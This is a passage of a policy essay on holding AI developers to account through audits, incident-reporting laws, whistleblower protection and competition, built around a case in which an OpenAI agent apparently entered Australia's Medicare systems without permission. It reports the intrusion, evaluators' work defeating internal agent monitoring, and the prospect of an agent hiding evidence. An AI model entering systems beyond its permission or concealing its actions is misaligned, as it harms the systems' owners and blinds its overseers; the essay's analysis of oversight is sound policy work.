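State laws can require what companies now do voluntarily. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check a developer's claims against its internal records, for example to see whether staff ran the tests they described and followed up on alarms. The main advantage over METR's arrangement is that a company can't cancel a compulsory audit because it disliked the last one.

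Requiring audits by law isn't enough, even in finance, where they have been compulsory for decades. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid its debts. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI auditors will need similar supervision, by people who understand the technology well enough to recognise a bad audit.

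Incident reporting is meant to work faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports, and the European Commission has had much stronger powers to enforce the Act since August 2026.

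| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Examining a model | No special power. The attorney general can investigate and sue | The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself or through outside experts |
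| Stopping a model | The law gives officials no such power | The Commission can restrict a model or have the company withdraw it from the European market |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Models used only inside the company | Large developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments | The Act mainly covers models on the European market |

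For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's limit for one violation is $1 million. The company could treat California's fine as a minor expense, but it could hardly do the same with Europe's. California's law is stronger than Europe's on unreleased models, where METR found the acceleration at Anthropic.

The Commission and state attorneys general also need technical experts for enforcement. Most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate AI products, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, which proposes that Congress pay for a network of experts to help them.

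### Whistleblowers

Evaluators and auditors depend heavily on what a company shows them, but employees may know what it has left out. Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing employees who report certain things, and let those employees seek a remedy if they are punished anyway.

Most of these laws protect reports of lawbreaking, which is a problem when few laws cover AI. Asterisk gives the example of an engineer who sees a model show dangerous capabilities during testing. If the company hasn't broken a law, the engineer may have no clearly protected way to report them. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting safety staff who report catastrophic dangers.

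The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has support from both parties, would protect employees nationwide who report security vulnerabilities or failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. A hostile administration that did nothing could therefore delay a case but not stop it, though six months is a long wait for an employee who has lost a salary.

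Private interviews with evaluators would be less risky for employees than going to the press. METR has proposed that all developers allow them.

### What would have shortened the Medicare delay?

No reporting deadline or whistleblower law could have helped between June and August, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. It needed better monitoring of its agents. An embedded evaluator might have helped by testing that monitoring in advance. For a review published in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A similar test in the spring might have helped OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner, though nobody has shown that these particular vulnerabilities delayed its discovery.

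Evaluators also need complete records. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers noticed gaps in OpenAI's data and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits. Complete records would be harder to get if an agent learned to hide evidence of what it had done.

With good security at Medicare, the Australian government could also have detected the intrusion itself, without depending on a foreign company's honesty. Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems before OpenAI traced the source.

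A reporting deadline could have helped once OpenAI knew about the incident. The table assumes that the law covered the incident, that the deadline was counted from when OpenAI found out, and that OpenAI told Australia on the last permitted day.

| Deadline | Days saved |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 7 to 37 |
| 5 days | 5 to 35 |
| 15 days | 0 to 25 |

Even with the 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard at least 35 days after the intrusion. Existing laws might not have saved any time. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover an agent that reads files. A report under the European rules would have gone to Brussels rather than Canberra. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, which doesn't help if that organisation doesn't know about the breach.

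A narrower rule would fit this case better. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system without permission would have to tell the system's owner within 72 hours of finding out. The rule would be easy to follow and would reveal few trade secrets, since the owner needs to know what the agent did, not how the company trained it.

The other mechanisms would probably have been slower. A yearly audit would come an average of six months after an incident, while the whole Medicare delay lasted 72 to 101 days. An employee who learned of the intrusion in August could have warned Australia, and legal protection might have made this more likely. Lawsuits and competition could have punished OpenAI only after someone revealed what happened, although fear of them might have led it to monitor its agents more carefully beforehand.

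### Which checks need a capable state?

Voluntary evaluations and competition can check companies with little help from government. METR's review shows that such evaluations can uncover important facts, but the company decides whom to admit, what to redact and whether to act on the findings. Competition lets customers leave, but only over problems they know about. These checks are useful when a company already wants to behave well or fears for its reputation, but weak when it would gain more by hiding a danger.

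Liability and whistleblower protection need courts that a rich company can't intimidate and laws that define what the company owes to victims and employees, but not a large AI agency. Someone who distrusts regulators could support both while adding very little to the state's power.

Audits, incident reports and inspections depend on a government agency that can supervise the auditors, understand the reports and respond to them. The agency needs engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. None of this requires watching the public, but these checks can't hold AI companies to account if the government is too weak to inspect those companies.
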